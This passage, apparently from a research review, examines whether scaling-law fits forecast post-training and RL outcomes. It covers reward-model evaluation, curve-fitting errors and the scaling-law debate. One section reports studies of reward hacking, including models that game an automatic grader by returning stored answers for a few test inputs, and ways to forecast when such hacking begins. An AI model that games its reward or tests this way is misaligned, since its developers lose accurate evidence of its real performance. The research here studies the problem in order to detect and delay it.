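Their experiments show that a standard accuracy test can favour the wrong reward model. They trained one reward model on answers from other language models and another on the policy's own answers. The first was more accurate on pairs of answers from other models, by 76% to 63%. On the policy's own answers, the second was more accurate, by 66% to 59%, and its scores had twice the variance. Reward models like the first trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

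After one pass over the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.40 for accuracy and 0.94 for the average of the two. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the comparison covered only a handful of rewards, including one that the researchers had deliberately made perfectly accurate but low in variance. High variance wasn't enough by itself. Among four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the best policies.

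Recent papers try to build reward model tests that better predict the policy's performance. *R-Align* (2026) evaluates generative reward models on whether their reasoning is sound as well as whether their verdict is right. On one dataset, this score correlated at 0.95 with RLHF results, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy. However, verdict accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, which left little variation to correlate with the results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking errors by how much they would harm training. Its measures usually predict the policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual preferences, reports a higher correlation with downstream performance than other benchmarks for both best-of-n and PPO.

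An average may also be the wrong summary of a reward model's results. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the policy's performance better than its average does. Overoptimization could explain this.

### Familiar problems or outside benchmarks?

When a rule can check the answers, developers can skip the reward model and measure the policy's pass rate, but they still have to choose the problems.

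Results on the held-out problems that Khatri and colleagues used for their curves are easier to forecast partly because there are 1,000 problems. With 16 answers per problem, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.4 percentage points, but it can be as large as 2.3 points on the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Late in a run, doubling the compute may add only two or three points, so noise of that size could hide the whole gain.

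The held-out problems also resemble the training problems. A forecast for an outside benchmark can fail because the training transfers less than expected, as may have happened with the Qwen runs on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues saw a consistent upward trend on the AIME 2024 problems, which they used as a separate check, but those are mathematics problems too.

A forecast of the held-out pass rate is therefore weak evidence that users will get a better product. A developer who cares about programming or customer service needs to measure performance on those tasks during the pilot runs and check whether it still rises with the pass rate. If it no longer does, fitting the pass rate more closely won't help predict that performance.

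People's preferences are harder to use this way because the raters' tastes affect the result, as they did in the subjective tests of Wang's reward models.

### Are safety behaviours ever the fitted outcome?

Researchers rarely fit scaling curves to refusal, sycophancy or reward hacking. Most of the comparisons reviewed in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cover only two to five model sizes. The review found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to meet a fixed safety target grows with model size.

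The paper proposes measuring that effort as

B(N) = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters and B is, for example, the compute needed to bring the rate of unsafe answers below a set limit. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. The choice of target matters, because a model could meet a limit on unsafe answers by refusing everything. The proposed target therefore also limits refusals of harmless requests and losses of capability.

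The first measurement uses public data on classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Attackers altered the inputs to make the classifiers fail, and developers trained the classifiers to resist. The training compute needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A classifier ten times as large needed about four times as much compute. A fit that excluded the largest classifier correctly predicted how much compute it would need, though within a fairly wide interval. This is one of the few extrapolation tests for a safety outcome, but the main task was spam detection, and a chatbot might behave differently.

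A pilot study then measured language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent relating effort to model size was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether effort grows more slowly than model size. Among the largest models, the exponents for false answers and dispositions approached 1. This can happen when a risk has several components that grow at different rates. For example, suppose the effort is 100 × n^0.4 + n^1.2, where n is relative model size. The local exponent is then 0.41 at n = 1 and 0.97 at n = 1,000, because the second component is a small part of the effort for small models and a growing share for larger ones.

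Evidence on sycophancy also depends on how it is defined. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small vision-language models score images of fantasy characters and found that the larger ones were less sycophantic (r = −0.96). By contrast, a study summarised in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found that a measure of visual sycophancy rose from 72% to 95% as models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 28% to 5%.

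*Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that resistance to sycophancy grew roughly with the logarithm of model size in five Qwen models. But the models came from three generations, and the two with 4 billion parameters scored 13.1 and 6.4. That gap is larger than the one between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, so the training recipe may matter as much as size.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even the best case, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an improved reward, had a hacking rate of 11.9%. A remedy that works on small models can also backfire on larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied training that pushes models to answer consistently. This training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none at 70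 billion, where hacking increased by 23% on average. The larger size had only ten runs for each type of misaligned model, but a developer who tested only the smaller models could have chosen a treatment that made hacking worse in larger ones.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts reward hacking in larger models. The researchers trained models on programming problems whose automatic grading had a known loophole. One model's program, for example, returned stored answers for a few test inputs and zero for everything else. The grader rewards such programs, so the training reward can rise through cheating as well as progress. The researchers therefore used a detector to identify hacks and forecast the step at which at least half of all rollouts would be hacks.

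For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. At each step it draws a batch of results and updates these probabilities. A result on one problem can also change the probabilities for others, since a rewarded hack can make hacking more likely elsewhere. The researchers fitted these effects to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the results of eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, using samples drawn from that model before reinforcement learning but no results from the reinforcement learning itself.

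| Basis of the forecast | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to the 0.6B model | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each 4B recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both forecasts were tested on five further runs of each recipe. The simulator did better than the real runs, probably because the onset varies a lot between runs, which makes the median of five a noisy estimate. The hacking rate before training was not enough to predict the onset, and some models that rarely hacked at first soon did so often.

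The researchers also used the forecasts to choose a better order for the training problems. In real runs, four orders selected with the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders. Developers who use more rollouts per problem to raise the pass rate may also make hacking start sooner. If a model finds a hack in one attempt in a thousand, the chance that at least one rollout contains it is 1.6% with 16 rollouts and 6.2% with 64.

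Deng and colleagues tested only two loopholes, and the small and large models trained on the same pool of problems. The method also needs a detector that recognises the hack. If a larger model finds a hack that the detector misses, the forecast and the measurements could agree while both are wrong.

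## How do extrapolated fits go wrong?

Extrapolated fits often go wrong because several curves fit the measured points similarly well but diverge beyond them. Researchers' choices about which runs to make, keep and plot can favour the wrong curve without making the fit look worse. Refitting the existing data in different ways catches many of these errors, but it does not catch a sharp change that begins beyond the largest run.

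### Two curves through the same points

Suppose a model solves 30% of held-out problems before reinforcement learning, and a researcher measures its pass rate after 1, 2 and 4 units of compute. The table compares two S-curves of the kind Khatri's team fitted. The first has A = 0.65, B = 1.0 and C_mid = 4, and the second has A = 0.90, B = 0.82 and C_mid = 11.8.

| Compute | Ceiling of 0.65 | Ceiling of 0.90 |
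|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3700 | 0.3700 |
| 2 | 0.4167 | 0.4135 |
| 4 | 0.4750 | 0.4750 |
| 8 | 0.5333 | 0.5526 |
| 16 | 0.5800 | 0.6373 |
| 64 | 0.6294 | 0.7800 |

Up to 4 units, the curves differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. With 1,000 problems and 16 answers to each, the standard error from sampling can be 0.4 points, so the measurements can't show which curve is right. At 64 units, the curves' forecasts differ by 15 points.

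When C is far below C_mid, the S-curve is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + [(A − R₀) / C_mid^B] × C^B

Early data can determine B and the quantity in brackets, but not A and C_mid separately. For example, if B is 1, doubling both the total gain and C_mid leaves the early curve almost unchanged. The only evidence of the ceiling, A, is the curve's bend, which a lower B also produces. Before the plateau, small measurement errors can therefore determine the fitted value of A.

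A researcher can check whether the data determine the ceiling A by fixing it at a series of values, refitting B and C_mid each time and comparing the errors. If 0.65 and 0.90 fit about equally well, the forecast should cover both. The search must also allow high ceilings. Khatri's team used a grid that stopped at 0.80, so it could not have returned 0.90 whatever the data. If training continued to 8 units, the curves would differ by 1.9 points, enough to distinguish from sampling error but perhaps not from the differences between repeated runs.

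### A high R² is easy to get

When scores rise a lot during training, almost any curve that rises at about the right rate gets a high R², because its errors are small relative to the total variation in scores. If the first S-curve in the table is the true one, the second still has an R² of 0.998 on the first three points.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted three formulas to the pretraining loss of one set of models, then used them to predict the loss of three runs with about ten times the compute of any model in that set.

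| Formula | R² within the fitted range | Error on the three large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with separate terms for size and data | 0.992 | 5.17% |
| Farseer, with more constants | 0.967 | 3.98% |
| Skaling, which lets size and data interact | 0.998 | 0.70% |

The formula with the lowest R² extrapolated better than Chinchilla's, and a difference of 0.006 in R² accompanied a sevenfold difference in error. Videau and colleagues report the average percentage error instead of R² for the large runs, because R² becomes unstable when there are only a few points from a narrow range.

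Using many checkpoints from one run can make a fit look better supported than it is. Each checkpoint starts from the one before, so a lucky stretch of training raises the scores of several in a row. The largest run by Khatri's team gave about 75 evaluation points. If neighbouring points' deviations from the curve had a correlation of 0.9, those 75 would be worth only about 4 independent points for estimating an average.

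In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues keep only the checkpoints that set a new record for validation reward, so that long runs don't get too much weight. This suits their goal of finding the best result at each budget. But records are partly due to lucky measurements, so the retained points may lie slightly above the true average, even though they bin rewards to limit this. Resampling whole runs is a safer way to estimate uncertainty than resampling single checkpoints.

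### Too few seeds and missing failures

Three repeated runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it. Khatri's team based its margin of 0.02 for asymptotes on three runs, so the margin could be much too narrow.

More repeats are practical only in very small experiments. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, averaged more than 1,000 seeds for each point on a curve for four-digit addition, but each run took less than two hours on one chip. They also found that results plotted against model size generally vary more between seeds than results plotted against, for example, the amount of data. A curve across model sizes therefore needs more repeats, even though large models take the most compute to train.

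Leaving out failed runs biases the forecast upwards. Suppose three of four runs reach a pass rate of 0.60 and the fourth collapses to 0.35. A curve fitted to the three successful runs predicts 0.60, but the expected pass rate for a new run is about 0.54, with a one-in-four chance of collapse.

The risk of collapse can also change with model size. Khatri and colleagues tested GSPO, a loss that weights whole answers instead of single tokens, and several runs diverged partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but repeatedly failed for the larger Scout model. A plot of only the recovered small runs would not have shown this risk.

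Researchers can have good reasons to leave out early or very small runs, as Gao's team did with its two smallest reward models. A model that performs near chance may contain no information about the later trend. But the choice of cutoff also affects the forecast, so readers need to see the fit with and without the excluded points.

### Choosing the curve after seeing the data

A researcher who tries three formulas, four starting points for the fitting range and two rules for outliers has 24 possible forecasts. If the researcher compares all 24 with the same held-out runs, the best match will look accurate partly by chance.

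Caballero and colleagues suggest one way to reduce this problem. They hold out the last few points of the fitting data and use them to choose how complex the formula should be. They then test the chosen formula on points at still larger scales, which they did not use to choose it.

Even with a fixed formula, the fitting procedure can change the prediction. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted pretraining scaling laws to three sets of models, varying one decision at a time. Using only models with up to about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best ratio of data to parameters.

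The initial guess mattered too. A fitting algorithm starts from guessed constants and improves them step by step, so it can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. On data reconstructed from the Chinchilla paper, a fit that started from the published constants gave almost exactly the published law. Starting from 4,500 different guesses led to a different law with a lower error. A replication that starts from the published constants may therefore reproduce the published law even when another law fits better.

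### Settings that suit only one size

A learning rate tuned on small models may be wrong for large ones. The large models then do worse than they could, and the curve flattens because of the learning rate rather than model size.

Li and colleagues measured how the choice of learning rate affects a fitted scaling law, using models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The best learning rate was 0.004 for the smallest models and 0.001 for the largest. The fitted law changed greatly depending on whether they tuned the rate for each model or used one rate throughout. Using 0.001 for every model gave the lowest fitting error, even though it was not the best rate for the small ones, so a close fit is not evidence that the models were well tuned.

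Reinforcement learning has more settings that can go wrong in this way. Cheng and colleagues found that two common additions to the objective, a KL penalty and a bonus for varied answers, gave the best reward on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. A developer who tuned these settings on easy problems and then trained a larger model on hard ones could mistake the instability for an effect of scale.

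Tuning at both the smallest and the largest feasible size will usually reveal the problem. If the best setting differs between them, the developer has to extrapolate the setting as well as the score.

### What counts as compute?

Two recipes can change places when the horizontal axis changes. The invented figures below give the cost of reaching the same pass rate.

| Measure of cost | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Cheaper |
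|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 1,000 | 600 | Recipe 2 |
| Rollouts | 256,000 | 307,200 | Recipe 1 |
| Tokens generated | 1.54 billion | 1.23 billion | Recipe 2 |
| GPU-hours | 192 | 246 | Recipe 1 |

Recipe 1 uses 256 rollouts per update with answers of 6,000 tokens, while recipe 2 uses 512 rollouts with answers of 4,000 tokens. Recipe 1's software is also faster, processing 8 million tokens per GPU-hour compared with 5 million for recipe 2.

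None of these measures is right for every purpose. GPU-hours are closest to what the developer pays, but here they favour recipe 1 only because its software is faster. Counting updates favours large batches because each update uses more answers. Cheng and colleagues count rollouts because nobody can reliably predict how long the answers will become. They reached similar conclusions about dividing the budget when they converted rollouts to tokens. Researchers who have recorded both measures can repeat the comparison on a second axis without further training.

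### When the result belongs to one model family

Many studies of reinforcement learning on language models use Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had solved 49.4% of the problems before training.

| What the reward depended on | Gain in percentage points |
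|---|---|
| Whether the answer was correct | 29.1 |
| Whether it matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Whether it matched a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, like a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Whether it contained a formatted final answer | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. A researcher who tested a new reward only on this Qwen model could see a smooth, rising curve and wrongly conclude that the reward was informative.

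Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. A plot of improvement against model size could therefore make a worthless reward appear to work better at scale.

A habit the model learned in pretraining is part of the explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the model reasoned in Python code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share of code answers to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. But if accuracy within each group had stayed the same, writing every answer in code would have raised the overall score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, so the model must also have become more accurate within at least one group.

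In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can strengthen such habits. Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. But GRPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach it, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The limit therefore favours tokens the model already tends to choose.

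Other researchers dispute how much this explains. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao's team found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

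According to *Checking the Checkers*, a third group of researchers argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that stronger models, including some outside the Qwen family, benefit more. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The results differed, so they must depend partly on the model being trained, not only on the quality of the answers. The question remains open, but contamination seems the most serious problem for forecasting, because a memorised benchmark can make almost any reward look useful.

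The starting score, R₀, needs checking as well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and even an irrelevant prompt sometimes gave it a high score before training. A poor prompt lowers R₀ and exaggerates the gain from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the score that the original model gets from a standard prompt with worked examples.

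Curves can also fail on a new model family for more ordinary reasons. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves that predict benchmark accuracy from pretraining loss. The error was about four times as large on model families left out of the fit as on new seeds of the original models. Random-reward controls, a second model family and a test released after the models would together expose most of these problems.

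### Breaks that earlier points don't reveal

Sometimes the trend itself changes. Caballero and colleagues describe such changes with a broken scaling law, which joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

x is the quantity being scaled and y is the outcome, such as the error rate. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope before the break. The slope changes by c₁ at the break, which is at x = d. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

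The last factor determines how much warning there is. The table shows its value for c₁ = 1.

| Position | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of d | 0.9999 | 0.67 |
| d | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Twice d | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A gradual break affects the curve well before the break point d, so a good fit may detect it. A sharp break changes the curve by only 0.01% at half of d, far less than the noise in any post-training experiment.

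The addition experiment had a sharp break at about 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had unlimited seeds, they needed data up to 415, so more repeats of small runs would not have helped. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate beyond a sharp break that lies far enough past the data.

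The broken law extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks in their comparison. But each break adds three constants, and with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve. The law also did badly on the new model families in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Its flexibility helps describe a break that has begun, but a developer can only guard against a later break by scaling up in stages and checking the forecast at each stage.

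### What a forecast should report

Readers often can't check for these errors because the papers leave out too much. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, most of them about pretraining.

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
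| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Most of the papers also reported no meaningful test of their law. Li and colleagues propose a detailed checklist for authors. For post-training forecasts, a short standard would cover the most damaging omissions:

- **Fix the form in advance.** Before the large runs start, write down the formula, fitting range, outcome and measure of compute. Report any later change together with the original forecast.
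- **Hold out the largest points.** Use them only for the final test, and give the error in the units of the outcome. Compare it with the error from assuming no further improvement, since a forecast near a plateau is easy to get right.
- **Put an interval on the forecast.** *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give only a single best estimate. In the example with two S-curves, the interval at 64 units should include both 0.63 and 0.78. Intervals need testing too: those of Hu and colleagues, designed to contain 80% of later results, contained 77.6%.
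- **List every run.** Include those that failed, restarted or fell outside the fitting range, with their seeds and settings and the reason for any exclusion.

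## Do post-training results follow scaling laws at all?

Post-training results often follow smooth curves, and a few have correctly forecast later results, but their coefficients seldom hold for a new model family or dataset. Researchers who disagree about whether scaling laws exist often disagree about whether a law must only fit existing results, also forecast later ones, or also hold for new model families and datasets.

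### Fit, forecast and transfer

The weakest standard for a scaling law is fit, which requires only that a simple formula pass close to the points already measured. Most published curves meet this standard, but several other formulas would also fit the same points. A stricter standard is forecast, which requires a formula fixed in advance to predict results outside the range used to fit it. The strictest is transfer, which requires the same coefficients to work for a new model family or dataset without refitting.

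*Predict before you train* (2026) studies particle-physics models trained on a billion jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. It fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, then trained five models with up to 113 times as much compute. The law predicted the loss of all five to within 0.7%. In reinforcement learning on language models, the published tests of longer runs reach only two to three times the compute used to fit the law.

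A formula can also transfer while its coefficients don't, as Tan's team found when it moved from Qwen to Llama models. This is a success if the goal is to describe the shape of the curve, but not if it is to predict a Llama score from Qwen experiments.

### Only 39% of tasks improved smoothly

The most direct sceptical evidence comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to pretraining loss. In the best case, the relation is

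y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x measures the model's loss on a validation text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to read.

The choice of validation text could even reverse a comparison between models pretrained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4. When the researchers measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, but when they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed better.

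Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three showed different trends in the two. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiments rather than the tasks. Lourie and colleagues call scaling laws "context-specific" and, to some extent, "investigator-specific".

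These are failures of fit and transfer. The paper doesn't test forecasts on held-out models. A task that fails the paper's test might still be predictable with another formula.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which Lourie, Hu and Cho wrote with two other researchers, takes up that possibility. It argues that no simple family of curves can describe every task, and it replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on the accuracy records of 144 pretraining runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the accuracy over the rest. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task, even though the researchers gave those curves the true later loss. The network also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the logistic curves and 50% for guessing.

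The improvement varied a great deal between tasks. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the task's average accuracy | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Logistic curve | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Neural network | 0.5 | 5.3 |

On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, assuming a logistic curve was the main obstacle to a good forecast. On BoolQ, none of the methods did much better than always guessing the same value. So a task can be predictable even if no simple formula fits it, but some tasks seem hard to predict by any available method.

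All of this evidence comes from pretraining, and it may make reinforcement learning look less regular than it is. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which affects its benchmark scores indirectly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards optimizes the pass rate directly, so the sceptical results are more relevant to forecasts for tasks unlike the training problems than for tasks similar to them.

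### What the sceptics found a year later

Lourie and Cho have since become more hopeful about small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), they and two Meta researchers found that scaling laws for pretraining loss appear in models with as few as 4 million parameters if the training settings are tuned thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 random combinations of settings at each model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. They fitted the accurate law to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million.

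Small models need this effort because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher has a 73% chance of finding such a setting after 16 random tries on the smaller model or four on the larger one. An earlier study that found no scaling law may have tried too few settings.

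Longer forecasts remained unreliable. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but implied very different values for the loss that would remain at unlimited scale, which nobody could measure at the tested sizes. This affected a comparison of two designs that differ in where they place a model's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. The design that was worse at every tested size would eventually overtake the other if each had its own estimated remaining loss, but not if both had the same one.

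Even the encouraging result holds only when every model has the same pretraining data. Models with equal loss then have similar capabilities, so researchers can compare designs by loss alone. Lourie and colleagues say this is no longer true when the data changes. Post-training almost always adds new data, so forecasters can't assume that equal loss means similar capabilities without testing it again.

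### Forecasts from public models

The main favourable evidence comes from models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Three numbers per model, roughly its general, reasoning and programming ability, accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores. If S stands for these three numbers, the law has two parts:

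log-odds of success on a new task = β · S + α

S = θ × log C + ν

C is the training compute. The law assumes that β and α are the same for all families. Researchers have to fit θ and ν separately for each family, because these describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability.

It also makes some sudden jumps look gradual. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success. A model that starts at 5% then rises to 19%, 51% and 83%. Ruan's team treats such a curve as a smooth and predictable S-shape. Lourie's 2025 paper classifies S-shaped improvement as irregular "breakthrough" scaling, because it is hard to extrapolate from the early part of the curve. The same measurements could therefore count as following a law under one paper's definition but not the other's.

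Ruan and colleagues did test forecasts, fitting their law to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and checking it on 30 trained with more. One test covered two techniques for improving answers to school mathematics problems: prompting the model to write out its reasoning, and voting, which takes the most common of five such answers. The law accurately predicted the stronger models' scores with and without these techniques. In the fitted law, the benefit of written reasoning also grew faster with ability than the benefit of voting.

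They published their fitted formulas in May 2024, then tested them in September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up, even on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. This result deserves more weight than a close fit to existing models, because almost no one else in this literature has published forecasts before the models came out.

It is weaker evidence about post-training than it first appears. Written reasoning and voting, which Ruan's team calls post-training techniques, don't change the model's weights. The forecasts also use the stronger model's own scores on other benchmarks, so someone has to train that model first. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. A developer could use the method to estimate whether a technique will still help a more capable model, but not how capable the next training run will make a model. The tests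 on agents were also small, with only GPT-4 and Claude 2 held out on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

Later work puts more weight on differences between model families and between skills. *Sloth* (2024) still assumes a few shared skills but lets families differ in how efficiently they acquire them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed hundreds of models and found that skill-specific patterns, which varied between benchmarks and families, described the data better than a single overall law.

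### Does the best attainable score stay put?

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to thousands of models that had been through post-training. They estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below, rather than the average score. This boundary shows roughly what good post-training can achieve. For models pretrained with 10^24 FLOPs, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

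They fitted an S-curve to the models released in one period, intending 98% of models to fall below it, and tested it on models from the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On mathematics, too many newer models exceeded the curve, because post-training for mathematics kept improving.

A boundary can meet the two-point target even if it is far too high, because all the new models then fall below it and the error is still only two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises boundaries for being too high, and it too stayed stable on those four benchmarks. Averaged over all six, the S-curve missed its target share by 2.2 points, while a single fixed boundary that ignored compute missed by 3.6. Accounting for compute therefore reduced the average error by only 1.4 points.

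Most of these forecasts also looked only about three months ahead, and the researchers left out newer models with compute outside the earlier range. The result shows that the boundary was stable over time within that range, but it doesn't test whether the boundary predicts the performance of larger models. The researchers acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary and require a new fit.

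### What developers have shown

The companies with the largest training runs have published curves for reinforcement learning, but usually with too little detail for others to test them. When OpenAI (2025) introduced its o3 model, it reported that reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. It had increased training compute by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains.

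Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), read the slopes off OpenAI's charts. In the chart for o1, the company's first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on AIME competition problems from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. A later chart, which used a different version of AIME, covers three tenfold increases for o1 and a fourth for o3. Over all four, the score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

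The two slopes agree, which suggests that the trend held when OpenAI moved to a new model. But both charts plot results already obtained, not predictions made in advance, and most of the points in the second come from o1. OpenAI also removed the absolute compute figures from the original o1 chart. Ord thinks the straight line is the middle of an S-curve. It has to bend soon in any case, because at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a further sixfold increase would take the score to 100%.

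Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its reinforcement learning "delivers smooth, predictable gains". The post supports this with two plots of performance against the number of training steps. In the first, pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the second, accuracy on held-out tasks rises smoothly. The second plot matters more, because a model can improve on its training problems partly by memorising them.

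The text accompanying the plots gives no equation or coefficients and doesn't state how much compute each step used. It also doesn't report that Meta used an early part of the run to forecast the rest and then checked the forecast. The same post reports fitting a scaling law to a series of small models for pretraining, so the omission is specific to reinforcement learning. Meta researchers had taken part in the study by Khatri's team, which did compare such forecasts with later results.

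Training steps may also be a poor measure of compute. Meta penalised long reasoning during training, and on some tests the model's reasoning grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew longer again. If the same happened in the plotted run, a late step may have used much more or less compute than an early one, and a line that is straight when plotted against steps would not be straight when plotted against compute.

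Meta also takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that training did not reduce the diversity of the model's reasoning. That is reasonable for 16 attempts, but pass@16 is a poor measure of rarer solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, its pass@16 on that problem is 8% and its pass@1024 is 99%, so losing the ability to solve it would hardly affect pass@16. Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in mathematics, that training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024 below that of the original model.

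No developer seems to have published both the result of a frontier model's reinforcement learning and a forecast of it dated before training began. Companies may well make such forecasts internally. Until they release some, their published curves are evidence that more training kept helping, but only weak evidence that anyone could have predicted how much it would help.

### How far the public studies are from the frontier

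The longest run by Khatri and colleagues, which is the largest public test of a forecast, trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. By their account, DeepSeek used the same number of GPU-hours, on an older type of chip, for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, and this was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. R1-Zero was a far larger model, and one of the leading ones at the start of 2025.

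Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 and a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ord reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and that a chart from its launch suggests that reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. These figures don't include the length of the run, so they can't be compared exactly with the largest public run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. But a single day on all 200,000 GPUs would use 48 times as much.

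The gap may not keep growing that fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of total training compute within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

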